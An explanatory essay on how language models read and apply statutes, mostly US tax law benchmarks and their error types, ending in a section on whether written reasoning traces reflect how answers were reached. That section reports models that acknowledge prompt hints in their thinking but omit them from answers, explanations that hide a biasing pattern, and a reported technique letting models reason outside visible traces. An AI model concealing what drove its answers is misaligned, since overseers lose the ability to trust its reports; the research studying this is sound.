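The label "152(d)(2)(C)" refers to section 152, subsection (d), paragraph (2), subparagraph (C). It gives a provision's location but not its content. Neighboring provisions have labels that differ by one character, and they often cover similar things. Confusing (C) with (D) wouldn't change anyone's tax, because Alice is a relative under both, so only a question that names the subparagraph can reveal the error. Confusing two subsections of section 1 does change the tax owed, because each has the rates for a different filing status.

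Citing a section that does not exist is a different error, and the best models have almost stopped making it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, checked whether the sections cited by 33 models exist in the statute book. The 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, invented 19% of the sections it cited. This check would not have caught GPT-3's mistake, since section 152(d)(2)(C) exists.

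Cross-references can also cause errors. Suppose Bob is Alice's qualifying child for 2015, and Charlie is Bob's qualifying child. Section 152(a) makes a qualifying child a dependent, so Bob is Alice's dependent. Under section 152(b)(1), anyone who is another taxpayer's dependent has no dependents of their own, so Charlie is not Bob's dependent despite being his qualifying child. The reader has to apply the definition twice, first with Bob as the child and then with Bob as the taxpayer.

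Role reversal means giving each person the other's part. Let C(x, y) stand for "x bears the relationship in (C) to taxpayer y", and A(x, y) for the same with (A). Someone is your ancestor exactly when you are their descendant, so

C(x, y) ⇔ A(y, x)

If Bob is Alice's son, C(Alice, Bob) is true and C(Bob, Alice) is false. A model that swaps the two people applies the wrong subparagraph even if it has read both subparagraphs correctly. Swapping siblings doesn't cause this error, because (B) covers both brothers and sisters, so a test with only siblings would never reveal it.

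### GPT-3's scores

In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues' best result on SARA's 100 yes/no test cases was 71%. The prompt contained the relevant section of the statute and the case, but no worked examples or request for reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score to 65%. When the prompt also contained four similar cases with their answers, adding the same sentence raised the score from 48% to 60%.

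Guessing would score 50%, and each score has a margin of about eight points either way, so neither change is strong evidence about the value of written reasoning. With ten worked cases that included human-written reasoning, GPT-3 scored 57% whether or not the prompt included the statutes, so it may have made little use of their text.

### Invented statutes

GPT-3 had probably seen the tax code in training, so its SARA answers mixed reading with memory. To remove the memory, the team wrote a program that generates statutes from made-up words. One of the simplest has three definitions:

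- Section 1001(a): "rolang" means any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- Section 1001(b): "soultratessly" means any oxideney or any chastiles.
- Section 1001(c): "parkinse" means any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 was asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It doesn't, because portles come under (c). GPT-3 correctly restated all three definitions, including (c), and noted that Alexis is a portle, but in the last line of its trace it concluded that (b) applied.

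The team varied the width *w* (the number of alternatives in each definition) and the depth *d* (the number of levels). The number of definitions is 1 + *w* + ... + *w*^(*d*−1), which is three for the example above and 13 for the largest form.

| Width and depth | Definitions | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wide, 2 deep | 3 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 wide, 2 deep | 4 | 70% | 98% |
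| 4 wide, 2 deep | 5 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 wide, 3 deep | 7 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 wide, 3 deep | 13 | 75% | 81% |

The two examples were solved questions about the same statute, one answered yes and the other no, and neither concerned the subsection in the real question. Each quoted its own subsection, compared the person's term with it and answered. With this procedure to copy, GPT-3 got all 1,000 questions on the simplest form right, so it evidently already had the ability but had not been using it.

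On larger statutes, GPT-3 still made wrong-clause errors, and the clause could be the only mistake. When asked about section 1001(c)(2), it wrote out the definition in (b)(2), labeled it (c)(2) and applied it correctly, so a reader who checked only the logic would have missed the error.

For comparison, the team rewrote each statute as plain numbered sentences ("Sentence 1", "Sentence 2") with the same definitions. Out of 9,000 questions, GPT-3 answered 6,537 correctly with the statutes and 6,562 with the sentences. The nested layout of the statutes was therefore not the main problem. But the questions still referred to the sentences by number, so GPT-3 may still have had trouble matching a number to its text.

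### Why GPT-3 kept answering yes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues count 2,272 errors in the 9,000 runs that used made-up words. Of these, 2,204 were false positives, 61 were false negatives, and in seven GPT-3 gave no clear answer. (Their accuracy table implies 2,355 errors in the same runs. Even if none of the extra 83 were false positives, the share would still be about 94%.)

The correct answer to half of the questions was no. GPT-3 therefore wrongly answered yes to about half of those, while getting nearly all of the others right. The overall accuracy of 78% doesn't show this difference.

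The design of the questions may explain this, because the person in the question always falls under some part of the statute. Alexis, for example, is a rolang under (c) rather than (b). A model that checks whether the person falls under the statute, but not which clause applies, will answer yes every time.

The wording tests fit this explanation. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time when the question was "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" and 52% when it was "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?" The second version emphasizes the part that is true. However, a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce some of the same errors. The two solved examples, one of which had the answer "no", could have corrected either fault.

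### DeonticBench

The best recent breakdown of such errors is in *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026). *DeonticBench* has 6,232 tasks that test "deontic" reasoning, which concerns what rules require, permit or forbid. Each task gives the rules and a question, and all but the housing tasks also give case facts. The tax cases come from SARA, the baggage problems from RULEARENA, and the questions on state housing law from a third collection. The 242 immigration appeals are new. For these, GPT-5-mini extracted the facts from published decisions, and people revised them to remove anything that gave away the outcome.

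A model can answer directly or write a Prolog program that a separate system runs. To write the program, it has to translate both the statute and the facts, whereas SARA's original Prolog version came with the statute already translated.

To find hard cases, the team had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every problem. A problem became a candidate if at least one of the six programs failed. Reviewers then removed ambiguous cases. The team kept some of the remaining problems as a test set and returned the others to the training data.

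Accuracy is the metric for the tax amounts and baggage fees. The other parts use macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible answers, so a model gains little by always giving the same one. Random guessing scores about 50 when the answers are evenly split.

| Part | All cases | Hard cases | Best score on hard cases | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, tax owed | 100 | 35 | 45.8% | GPT-5.2-Codex, program without examples |
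| SARA, yes/no | 276 | 30 | 70.0 F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct |
| Airline baggage | 300 | 80 | 95.5% | GPT-5.2-Codex, program with examples |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 F1 | GPT-5.1, program with examples |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 F1 | GPT-5.1, direct |

The team chose the cases because models had failed them, so these scores don't estimate how often a model gets an ordinary tax case wrong. The tested models include the three whose failures were used to select the cases. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval around 45.8% runs from about 32% to 63%.

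The housing scores look especially strange because the general-purpose models, answering directly, scored between 17 and 32, far below random guessing. Scores this low could come from selecting questions that models get wrong, but also from a doubtful answer key. One example asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are "first heard in municipal court", and the expected answer is yes. A lawyer might reasonably answer no, because the statutes also give jurisdiction to district courts and make the municipal court the proper one where no district court operates.

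The team also varied reasoning effort on the 35 tax cases. More effort did not consistently raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, though with so few cases only a large effect would be visible.

### One tax bill, several ways to miss it

An example from the benchmark shows where errors can enter. Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016. In 2017 Alice kept up a home for their son, born in 2000, had a gross income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. She takes the standard deduction. Under SARA's version of the tax code, her tax works out as follows:

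1. Harold died within the previous two years and Alice keeps a home for a dependent child, so she counts as a "surviving spouse" and uses the rates for joint returns.
2. Her taxable income is $236,422 − $6,000 (standard deduction) − $4,000 (two exemptions) = $226,422.
3. Her income tax is $35,928.50 + 0.36 × ($226,422 − $140,000) = $67,040.42.
4. As an employer, she owes unemployment tax of 0.06 × (6 × $5,012) = $1,804.32.
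5. The total is $68,844.74, which the answer key cuts to $68,844.

A model that used the rates for single people in step 1 would be applying the wrong rule. It would arrive at the same wrong rates if it recorded the wrong year for Harold's death, but the error would then be in the facts. If it reversed the roles in step 4 and charged the unemployment tax to the workers, it would calculate Alice's bill as $67,040.

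Dou and colleagues classified the errors of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 by comparing the models' programs with reference programs. They used only cases that the models had failed on every attempt.

| Part | Worked examples in prompt? | Wrong rule | Wrong fact or person | Numerical | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, tax owed | Yes | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| SARA, tax owed | No | 35% | 52% | 13% | None |
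| SARA, yes/no | Yes | 55% | 45% | None | None |
| SARA, yes/no | No | 47% | 42% | 12% | None |
| Airline baggage | Yes | None | None | 100% | None |
| Airline baggage | No | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| State housing law | Yes | 97% | None | None | 3% |
| State housing law | No | 94% | None | None | 7% |
| Immigration appeals | Yes | 43% | 12% | None | 42% |
| Immigration appeals | No | 77% | None | None | 23% |

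In the tax calculations, wrong facts outnumber both wrong rules and numerical errors, which is surprising because SARA's descriptions are only a few sentences long. Dou and colleagues report that the models often found the right rule and then misrecorded a filing status or a dependency relationship. A better calculator alone would therefore not fix most of these errors.

The figures are weaker evidence about written traces than about programs. In Prolog, the order of the names determines the roles, so `dependent(bob, alice, 2015)` makes Bob the dependent, and swapping the names makes Alice the dependent. English marks the roles with grammar, as in "Bob is Alice's dependent", so a model may reverse them less often in a trace. On the hard yes/no cases, o3 scored 60 when it answered directly and 32 when it wrote a program without examples, and GPT-5.1 scored 54 and 20. Some program errors probably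 don't occur in ordinary prose, but the cases were chosen because programs had failed on them, which exaggerates the gap.

A trace can also hide an error that a program would expose. The program for Alice's tax has to specify who paid whom, while a trace can include "the wages are subject to unemployment tax" without identifying the taxpayer.

The categories also overlap. A skipped condition has no category of its own and would presumably count as a wrong rule. The "numerical" category includes choosing which bags travel free. Linda, a business-class passenger, checks four bags, two of them without the basic fee. The surcharge on her 54-pound bag is $30 if it is one of those two and $100 if it is not. The cheapest choice gives a total of $1,166, including the ticket. A program that picks the wrong pair will get $1,236, and its error would count as numerical even if all its arithmetic is correct.

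The reference programs aren't a perfect guide to the right clause either. The team accepted a program if it ran without errors and produced the expected answer, and people checked samples. In one example, the team describes section 152(b)(1) as the rule that makes a qualifying child a dependent. That rule is in section 152(a)(1), while (b)(1) is the exception that treats Bob as having no dependents of his own. The program still gets the right answer because both provisions depend on the fact that Bob is Alice's qualifying child.

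### Letting the model look things up

In these tests, the whole statute was in the prompt. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put it in a file that the model could search and read with command-line tools. A model that reaches the word "dependent" in section 151 can open section 152 before going on.

With one such set-up, GPT-5.2 went from 30% to 60% on the 35 hard tax cases, and Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, went from 53% to 77%. A much smaller version, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. An open model scored highest, although the team concludes that frontier models gain and open-source ones get worse. Timeouts also explain part of the losses, since a quarter of the open models' runs in this set-up exceeded the ten-minute limit.

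The scores don't show whether the gains came from following cross-references, because the tools also let models do arithmetic in Python and recover from their mistakes. The baseline scores also aren't very stable. GPT-5.1 scored 54% here when it answered directly, compared with 16% in the original study of the same cases.

### Remembered law

In Alice's case, the text in the prompt also differs from the real law. SARA uses the statute's basic dollar amounts without the yearly adjustments for inflation. A surviving spouse in 2017 actually had a standard deduction of $12,700, not $6,000, and each exemption was worth $4,050, not $2,000. The actual tax brackets were also more generous. Under the real 2017 law, Alice's income tax would be about $47,259, almost $20,000 less than SARA's answer. A model that relied on its memory of 2017 law could therefore write a trace that is correct under that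 law and still be marked wrong.

GPT-3's memory of statutes was also unreliable. Without the statute in the prompt, it described section 152(d)(2)(A) as covering a "brother or sister by whole or half blood". Siblings are in (B), which mentions stepsiblings but not half-siblings. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the text of 530 sections of federal law, and it never recited one exactly. Its version resembled the requested section barely more than a random section of the same title. It was much better at identifying a section from its text, and correctly named eight of SARA's nine.

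The problem also occurs outside law. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models told to reason from counterfactual premises often used only their stored knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) hypothesizes that recall of facts competes with reasoning from the premises, but the mechanism is unknown.

A direct legal test is to change the statute and see whether the answer changes. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 31 kinds of revision, such as adding a condition, widening the class of offenders or changing a penalty. The five models tested did poorly when the revision should have changed the outcome, though they were reliable when it should not have. A model that ignored the new text and relied on its memory of the old statute would show the same pattern, but memory is only one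 possible cause. The models also did worse when a revision was implicit in the wording, which Han and colleagues take as a sign of keyword matching.

Newer models do fairly well on a similar task. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included altered provisions in a test on Chinese environmental enforcement. The five best models, among them GPT-5.5, scored between 70 and 78 out of 100. Without scores for the same cases under the unaltered law, we can't tell how many points the models lost because they relied on their memory of the original provisions.

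A model can default to either the old law or the new one. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a small test on Indian contract law, GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on forming a contract but only seven of ten on specific relief and the 2018 amendments. On those ten questions, the models tended to repeat the earlier law.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found the opposite in China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. A dispute that reaches court in 2023 may still fall under the old law if the events took place in 2016. Nine models had to name which provisions applied in real cases, and which version of each. Their answers overlapped with the courts' citations by more than 70% when the new code governed, and by less than 25% when the old law did.

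The models had some knowledge of the old law. They could tell which version a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and they answered over 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly. A hint about those rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16%. Perhaps models default to whichever version was more prominent in their training data, which would explain why the Indian and Chinese results are opposite.

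Putting the right version of the statute in the prompt helps a great deal. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote questions whose answers depend on when the events happened. In one, a German police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful until an amendment allowed it that August.

On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, partly because it declined to answer 25 of them. When a search system supplied the provisions in force on the relevant date, its accuracy rose to about 80%. GPT-5.2 improved from 50% to 73%. Because the system filtered out later versions, a model that still applied one must have drawn it from memory. But the system sometimes supplied the wrong provisions, so memory accounts for only some of the remaining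 errors.

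## How far newer models and longer reasoning have reduced the errors

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in a livestream on March 14, 2023, the presenter gave it the wrong version of the tax code, and nobody on stage noticed. He pasted in about 16 pages of the code and seven sentences about Alice and Bob, a married couple with a son, and asked GPT-4 to spell out its reasoning without skipping steps. It calculated that the couple owed $10,597.68 for 2018, and OpenAI presented this as proof of what the model could do.

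Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, recognized the facts as a SARA case, identical down to a stray percent sign. The statutes were SARA's edited ones too, and under those GPT-4's answer is right:

1. The couple's income is $36,991 + $41,990 = $78,981.
2. The standard deduction of $24,000 leaves $54,981.
3. The tax is 15% of the first $36,900 plus 28% of the remaining $18,081, which comes to $5,535 + $5,062.68 = $10,597.68.

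But SARA uses 1990s tax rates and leaves out section 1(j), which lowered them starting in 2018. When the team restored section 1(j) and repeated the test, GPT-4 applied the new rates and gave the correct tax, $6,216.72. SARA's answer file lists $10,598, which probably explains why OpenAI thought GPT-4's first answer was right.

### GPT-4 on all of SARA

The team then ran GPT-4 on the other cases, and it got 186 of the 276 yes/no questions right (67%). GPT-3's best score had been 71%, on 100 of these questions and with only the relevant section in the prompt instead of all nine. These results therefore give no evidence that GPT-4 was better at testing conditions.

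One of the failures concerned the spouse exemption in section 151(b). Alice and Bob were married and filed jointly, and Bob had no income in 2015. Asked whether Alice could receive an exemption for Bob, GPT-4 answered "True" and cited the marriage, the joint return and Bob's lack of income as reasons, even though the joint return rules the exemption out. It also did not mention whether Bob was anyone's dependent, though that could not have changed the answer here.

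In the 100 tax calculations, GPT-4 declined to answer twice. Of the other 98 answers, 76 were within 10% of the correct tax, 46 within 1% and 31 within a dollar. Blair-Stanek and colleagues read the traces of the 22 answers that were at least 10% off and found 30 errors, none of them in the arithmetic. In ten cases, GPT-4 disallowed personal exemptions for a year between 2010 and 2017, although the exemption amount is zero only from 2018. In seven it used the wrong standard deduction, and in two it ignored the federal unemployment tax that Alice owed on wages she had paid.

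However, the team read only the worst answers. Another 45 were more than a dollar off but within 10%, and arithmetic errors would be more likely among those. The review traced GPT-4's large errors to misreading the statute, but it can't establish that GPT-4 calculated reliably.

### What a 10% tolerance hides

Misreadings can also produce small differences. Take the SARA case of Alice the widow, who employed six farm workers and owes $68,844.74. These are the results of some serious mistakes, alone and together:

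| Mistake | Tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No exemptions for Alice and her son | $70,284.74 | +2.1% |
| No unemployment tax | $67,040.42 | −2.6% |
| Rates for single people instead of a surviving spouse | $73,088.24 | +6.2% |
| All three | $72,723.92 | +5.6% |

A test that accepts answers within 10% would mark all of these correct. The last answer omits two taxes or allowances that clearly apply on these facts and puts Alice in the wrong category. It is still closer to the right amount than the answer before it, because omitting the unemployment tax partly offsets the other two mistakes.

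If a mistake changes taxable income by *d* and the taxpayer's top rate is *r*, the tax *T* changes by *r* × *d*, as long as the rate stays the same. The test misses the mistake when

*r* × *d* ≤ 0.1 × *T*

Wrongly refusing one $2,000 exemption to someone taxed at 15% adds $300 to their tax, which the test counts as an error only if the correct tax is below $3,000. GPT-4's ten misreadings of section 151 are therefore a minimum, since it may have made the same mistake for taxpayers who owed more and still passed.

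The same tolerance makes progress since then harder to measure. Sadowski and Chudziak found that by 2026, GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the correct answer on 97% of 91 SARA cases. That is a large improvement on GPT-4's 76 out of 98, but some of GPT-5 mini's answers could contain errors like Alice's.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple federal returns for 2024. The test comes from Column Tax, a company that develops tax calculation software. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with every checked line correct on 32% of returns, or 52% if each line could be off by up to $5. Skipping a condition can change a line by only a few dollars, so the more lenient score can still count a return with that error as correct.

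Much of that gap came from one instruction. A taxpayer with taxable income below $100,000 must look up the tax in a printed table, but the models often applied the percentage rates directly. For a head of household with $26,000, Claude Opus 4 took 10% of $16,550 and 12% of the remaining $9,450 and got $2,789. The table lists $2,792 because it gives everyone between $26,000 and $26,050 the tax on the midpoint, $26,025. Claude's arithmetic was correct, but it used the wrong method for that income. Under the $5 allowance, its answer counts as correct.

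### Scores in the autumn of 2026

The clearest sign of progress is that GPT-6 Luna solved almost five times as many of RULEARENA's tax problems in November 2026 as GPT-4o had in 2024.

The best scores on PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) rose quickly within a single year. PolicyEngine develops software that simulates taxes and benefits. Each model receives descriptions of 100 US households and has to give 18 outputs, including income tax, credits and benefits. In the September 30, 2026 snapshot of 46 models, GPT-6 Sol gave the exact answer 95.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 93.7%. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 88.2%, so the best error rate fell by more than half in five months. Newer releases don't always score higher, though. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol and scored 90.6%.

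The models receive no statutes and have no tools, so they must recall the 2026 rules. A wrong credit could mean that a model failed to recall the income limit, recalled it but didn't check the income against it, or miscalculated. PolicyEngine takes the reference answers from its own software and warns that they are not "administrative truth", so a small share of the disagreements may be due to PolicyEngine's mistakes.

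A score of 95% per output also doesn't show how many households a model gets completely right. If errors are independent, the same compounding as for the twelve conditions gives 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, for the 18 outputs per household. The true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, depending on how much the errors cluster in the same households.

DAPLab's *TaxLab* measures the accuracy of both individual fields and final results on tax returns. Agents prepare 2025 returns for 55 invented taxpayers. They can consult IRS guidance and must question a simulated taxpayer to get some of the facts. Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9% of the checked fields correctly and reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of returns with every checked field correct, at 64.0%, so at least 17.8% of Fable 5.1's returns had the right final result but a wrong entry in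 another field.

The 64% is twice the best TaxCalcBench score from July 2025, but the agents in TaxLab had more help. Access to the IRS documents alone raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points.

### The same model with and without thinking

Newer models differ from older ones in much more than the length of their reasoning, so a cleaner test is to run the same model with and without extended thinking, or chain of thought. PolicyBench includes such a comparison by accident. It had required Claude Opus 5 to return its answers in a set format through a tool call, which switched off extended thinking, and the model scored 84.0%. When PolicyEngine made the tool call optional, thinking was on and the score rose to 90.0%.

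The change of format might account for some of those six points. Claude Fable 5.1 reasoned in both of its runs, and switching from a plain structured reply to an optional tool call raised its score by 0.9 points. If format mattered about as much for Opus 5, thinking still produced most of the gain. Thinking removed up to three of every eight errors, but the results don't show which kinds.

*TaxEval*, a set of expert-written tax questions from the model-testing company Vals AI, has more of these pairs. Vals AI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade both the answers and the steps leading to them.

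| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens per question, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 74.0% | 525, 3,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.6% | 72.0% | 603, 2,080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71.5% | 73.7% | 627, 1,360 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% | 74.9% | 878, 3,040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 1,150, 3,090 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 71.6% | 75.7% | 1,280, 2,670 |
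| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.9% | 73.1% | 953, 2,870 |

Most of the gains are small. With 1,223 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so only the two Grok models improved by clearly more than chance could explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.6 points while writing almost seven times as much.

TaxEval may understate the value of thinking, because it seems to measure something that has hardly changed in two years. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 74.8%. Vals AI has retired the test because scores stopped rising, although the best is only 80.4%. Disputed reference answers or a strict grader could produce such a ceiling. Only about 17% of the questions are classed as numerical, so better arithmetic would raise the total score only slightly.

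### What extra steps can repair

With longer reasoning, a model can split section 151(b) into conditions and match each one to a fact. It can also write down intermediate amounts, such as the $18,081 in Alice and Bob's tax, before giving the total, and recheck any line that looks wrong.

None of this helps much if the model starts from a misreading. Suppose it reads the rule correctly with probability *q* and then carries out each of *n* steps correctly with probability *a*. If any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a correct one is

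*q* × *a*ⁿ

If a model chooses the right rule with probability *q* = 0.9 and gets each of 20 steps right with probability *a* = 0.98, it applies the right rule without error about 60% of the time. If longer reasoning raises *a* to 0.999, this rises to 88%. Even perfect steps would raise it only to 90%, because the model would still apply the wrong rule in the other 10% of cases.

Rechecking an answer can also raise *q*, but only if the model rereads the statute. GPT-4 justified Alice's exemption by the marriage, the joint return and Bob's lack of income. All three reasons would have passed a check against the facts. GPT-4 was wrong about what section 151(b) requires, and it could have found that mistake only by rereading the provision.

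Bock and colleagues ran each model on TaxCalcBench at five levels of thinking, from the minimum to the maximum it allowed. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly with more thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving above a certain level, perhaps because most of its remaining errors came from rules it had misremembered.

On one of the returns, more reasoning fixed one error but exposed another. The taxpayer had bought health insurance through a government marketplace and needed Form 8962, which compares income with the federal poverty level. At lower levels of thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash often left the form out. At the highest level it included the form, but it invented line descriptions and used the official 2024 poverty level of $15,060, when the 2024 form uses the 2023 level of $14,580.

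Bock and colleagues give this as their typical example of a "calculation error", a category that covers most of the failed returns. Better arithmetic would not have changed the poverty level, so the category evidently includes misapplied rules, not only arithmetic errors.

### Arithmetic, rules and memory

*TaxReasoning*, presented by Hu, Wu and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested 13 models on 940 questions about Chinese tax law, removing one difficulty at a time to find out what holds models back. The newest models date from 2025. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model had to remember the rules and do the arithmetic itself. With "program of thought", it wrote code that a computer then ran, so it no longer had to do the arithmetic. In other versions, the model could search 90 tax documents as it reasoned, or received the documents that experts had marked as relevant. An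 answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2% of the right value.

| Model | Chain of thought | Program | Search while reasoning | Relevant documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 7.8% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.5% | 19.8% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 19.6% | 21.6% | 45.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.4% | 25.5% | 56.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 38.0% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
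| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 29.4% | 60.3% | 64.1% |

Most models did worse with the programs, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle. Hu and colleagues suggest that the tasks need dozens of lines of code with many linked conditions, which most models can't keep consistent. They make an exception for OpenAI's reasoning models, but o3 gained only two points.

The relevant documents made a much bigger difference, mainly to the reasoning models. GPT-4o gained only two points from them. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so the gap between them is a fair indication of what reasoning training adds. That gap was about 16 points when both relied on memory and 24 when both had the documents. Long reasoning seems to help more when the model has the relevant law.

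Even with the right documents, the best model failed more than a third of the questions. Two accountants who could look things up averaged 82% on a sample of 50, and two who couldn't averaged 61%. This is a rough benchmark because the samples are small, but it suggests that most of the questions have findable answers.

The team also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failed chain-of-thought answers. In 29 of them the model had picked out or applied the wrong rule, in 14 it relied on invented or outdated law, in five it misunderstood the question, and in two it made arithmetic errors. When the team evaluated weaker models' final expressions with an external calculator, they found that many open models had set the problem up correctly but miscalculated the answer. Better arithmetic can therefore explain a good part of the difference between weak and strong models, but further gains in arithmetic would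 help strong models little.

An early mistake can affect every later step of a long calculation, as it did in DeepSeek-R1's answer to a tax question about a small business. Lee has taxable income of ¥2,400,000 and a separate disability relief of ¥10,000, and a rule halves the tax on the first ¥2,000,000. DeepSeek-R1 used an outdated limit of ¥1,000,000 to look up the rate, apportion the relief and halve the result, and arrived at a reduction of ¥141,000.

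The paper gives the correct reduction as ¥324,750, but its own solution puts the disability relief at ¥6,000 in one step and ¥10,000 in another. Using ¥10,000 throughout, the formula gives

(¥634,500 − ¥10,000 × 2,000,000 / 2,400,000) × 50% + ¥10,000 = ¥323,083

which is 0.5% lower. If the benchmark's answer key has the same slip, a model that calculated correctly would fail this question, since the tolerance is only 0.2%.

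### The newest models

Most of these tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the latest Gemini 4 models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon on professional tasks in late November and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Law is one of 11 fields in that test, alongside chip design, biology and quantitative trading, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how well these models apply statutes.

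Slightly older models have similar scores on LegalBench, the collection that Guha and colleagues assembled. The three leaders on October 1, 2026 were Claude Fable 5 at 88.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.5% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.3%, which are too close to rank the models. Longer assignments leave more room for scores to differ. On Vals AI's *tax agent bench*, which has 193 private questions, Fable 5.1 scored 77.6% and took about 29 minutes per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.1% in about 17 minutes at less than half the cost.

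The strongest models can also still start from an unconfirmed premise. Surge AI describes a separating couple who asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5, second on PolicyBench, told them without checking that they weren't legally married and recommended that they keep the accounts separate. In the United States, divorcing spouses can often transfer retirement savings to each other without paying tax, and unmarried couples can't, so the advice depended on whether they were married. Asking them could have settled this, but a longer analysis of the accounts would not have.

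## What a written trace shows about how the answer was reached

Judging the faithfulness of a trace, meaning the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the answer, requires evidence beyond the trace itself. The five-line trace that wrongly gave Alice an exemption for Bob never mentioned that Bob was his mother's dependent, but the model may still have considered dependency. Even if the trace had tested every condition, the answer might not have rested on those tests.

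### When a condition is missing from the text

A model can take a fact into account without writing about it. It calculates each token from the whole prompt, so a sentence about Bob's mother can make "yes" less likely even if the word "dependent" never appears in the trace. Similarly, a tax adviser who approves Alice's exemption doesn't write down every fact the adviser relied on, such as that Bob is a human being.

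The reader may also have only part of what the model wrote. *Lie to Me* (2026) slipped hints about the answer into questions, then searched for acknowledgments of the hint in both the models' thinking and their final answers. The gap was widest for three models:

| Model | Thinking mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
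| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The percentages are approximate because the search relied on keywords, but the gap is too large to be a counting error. Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have concluded that it ignored the hints. The people who found the lawfulness step missing from GPT-5.4's human-rights assessments were in a similar position because they had only the final text.

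Even a trace shown in full may omit some of the model's work. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which generally means running the same layers of a network several times before writing a token. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch's account of that report, the technique lets the model work outside the usual sequential thinking. If this third-hand account is right, a step missing from Astra's trace is weaker evidence that the model skipped it than the same gap in an older model's trace.

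Changing the facts gives better evidence. A researcher can run Alice's case with and without the sentence about Bob's mother and compare the answers. If the model says "yes" both times, dependency played no part in its answer, so it did skip the condition rather than just leave it out of the trace. If the answer changes to "no", the model can use the fact when the description includes it. That doesn't prove that the model considered dependency when the description didn't mention it, because the added sentence may have prompted it to.

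### When the tests did not decide the answer

A trace can also include a test of every condition even though the answer was, in effect, fixed beforehand. This is clearest when the format puts the verdict before the reasoning, as the spacecraft benchmark did. But a model that writes its reasoning first can still slant it towards an answer suggested elsewhere in the prompt.

In 2023, researchers began to test whether a written trace shows how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models they tested then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces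 short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. How often it changed varied widely from task to task.

In Alice's case, the second method would replace the line "Bob was nobody's dependent. Met" with "Bob was his mother's dependent. Not met" and let the model finish. If the model still grants the exemption, the altered line did not control the answer. But that may be because the model detected that the line contradicts the description and correctly disregarded it.

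Most later work uses hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure:

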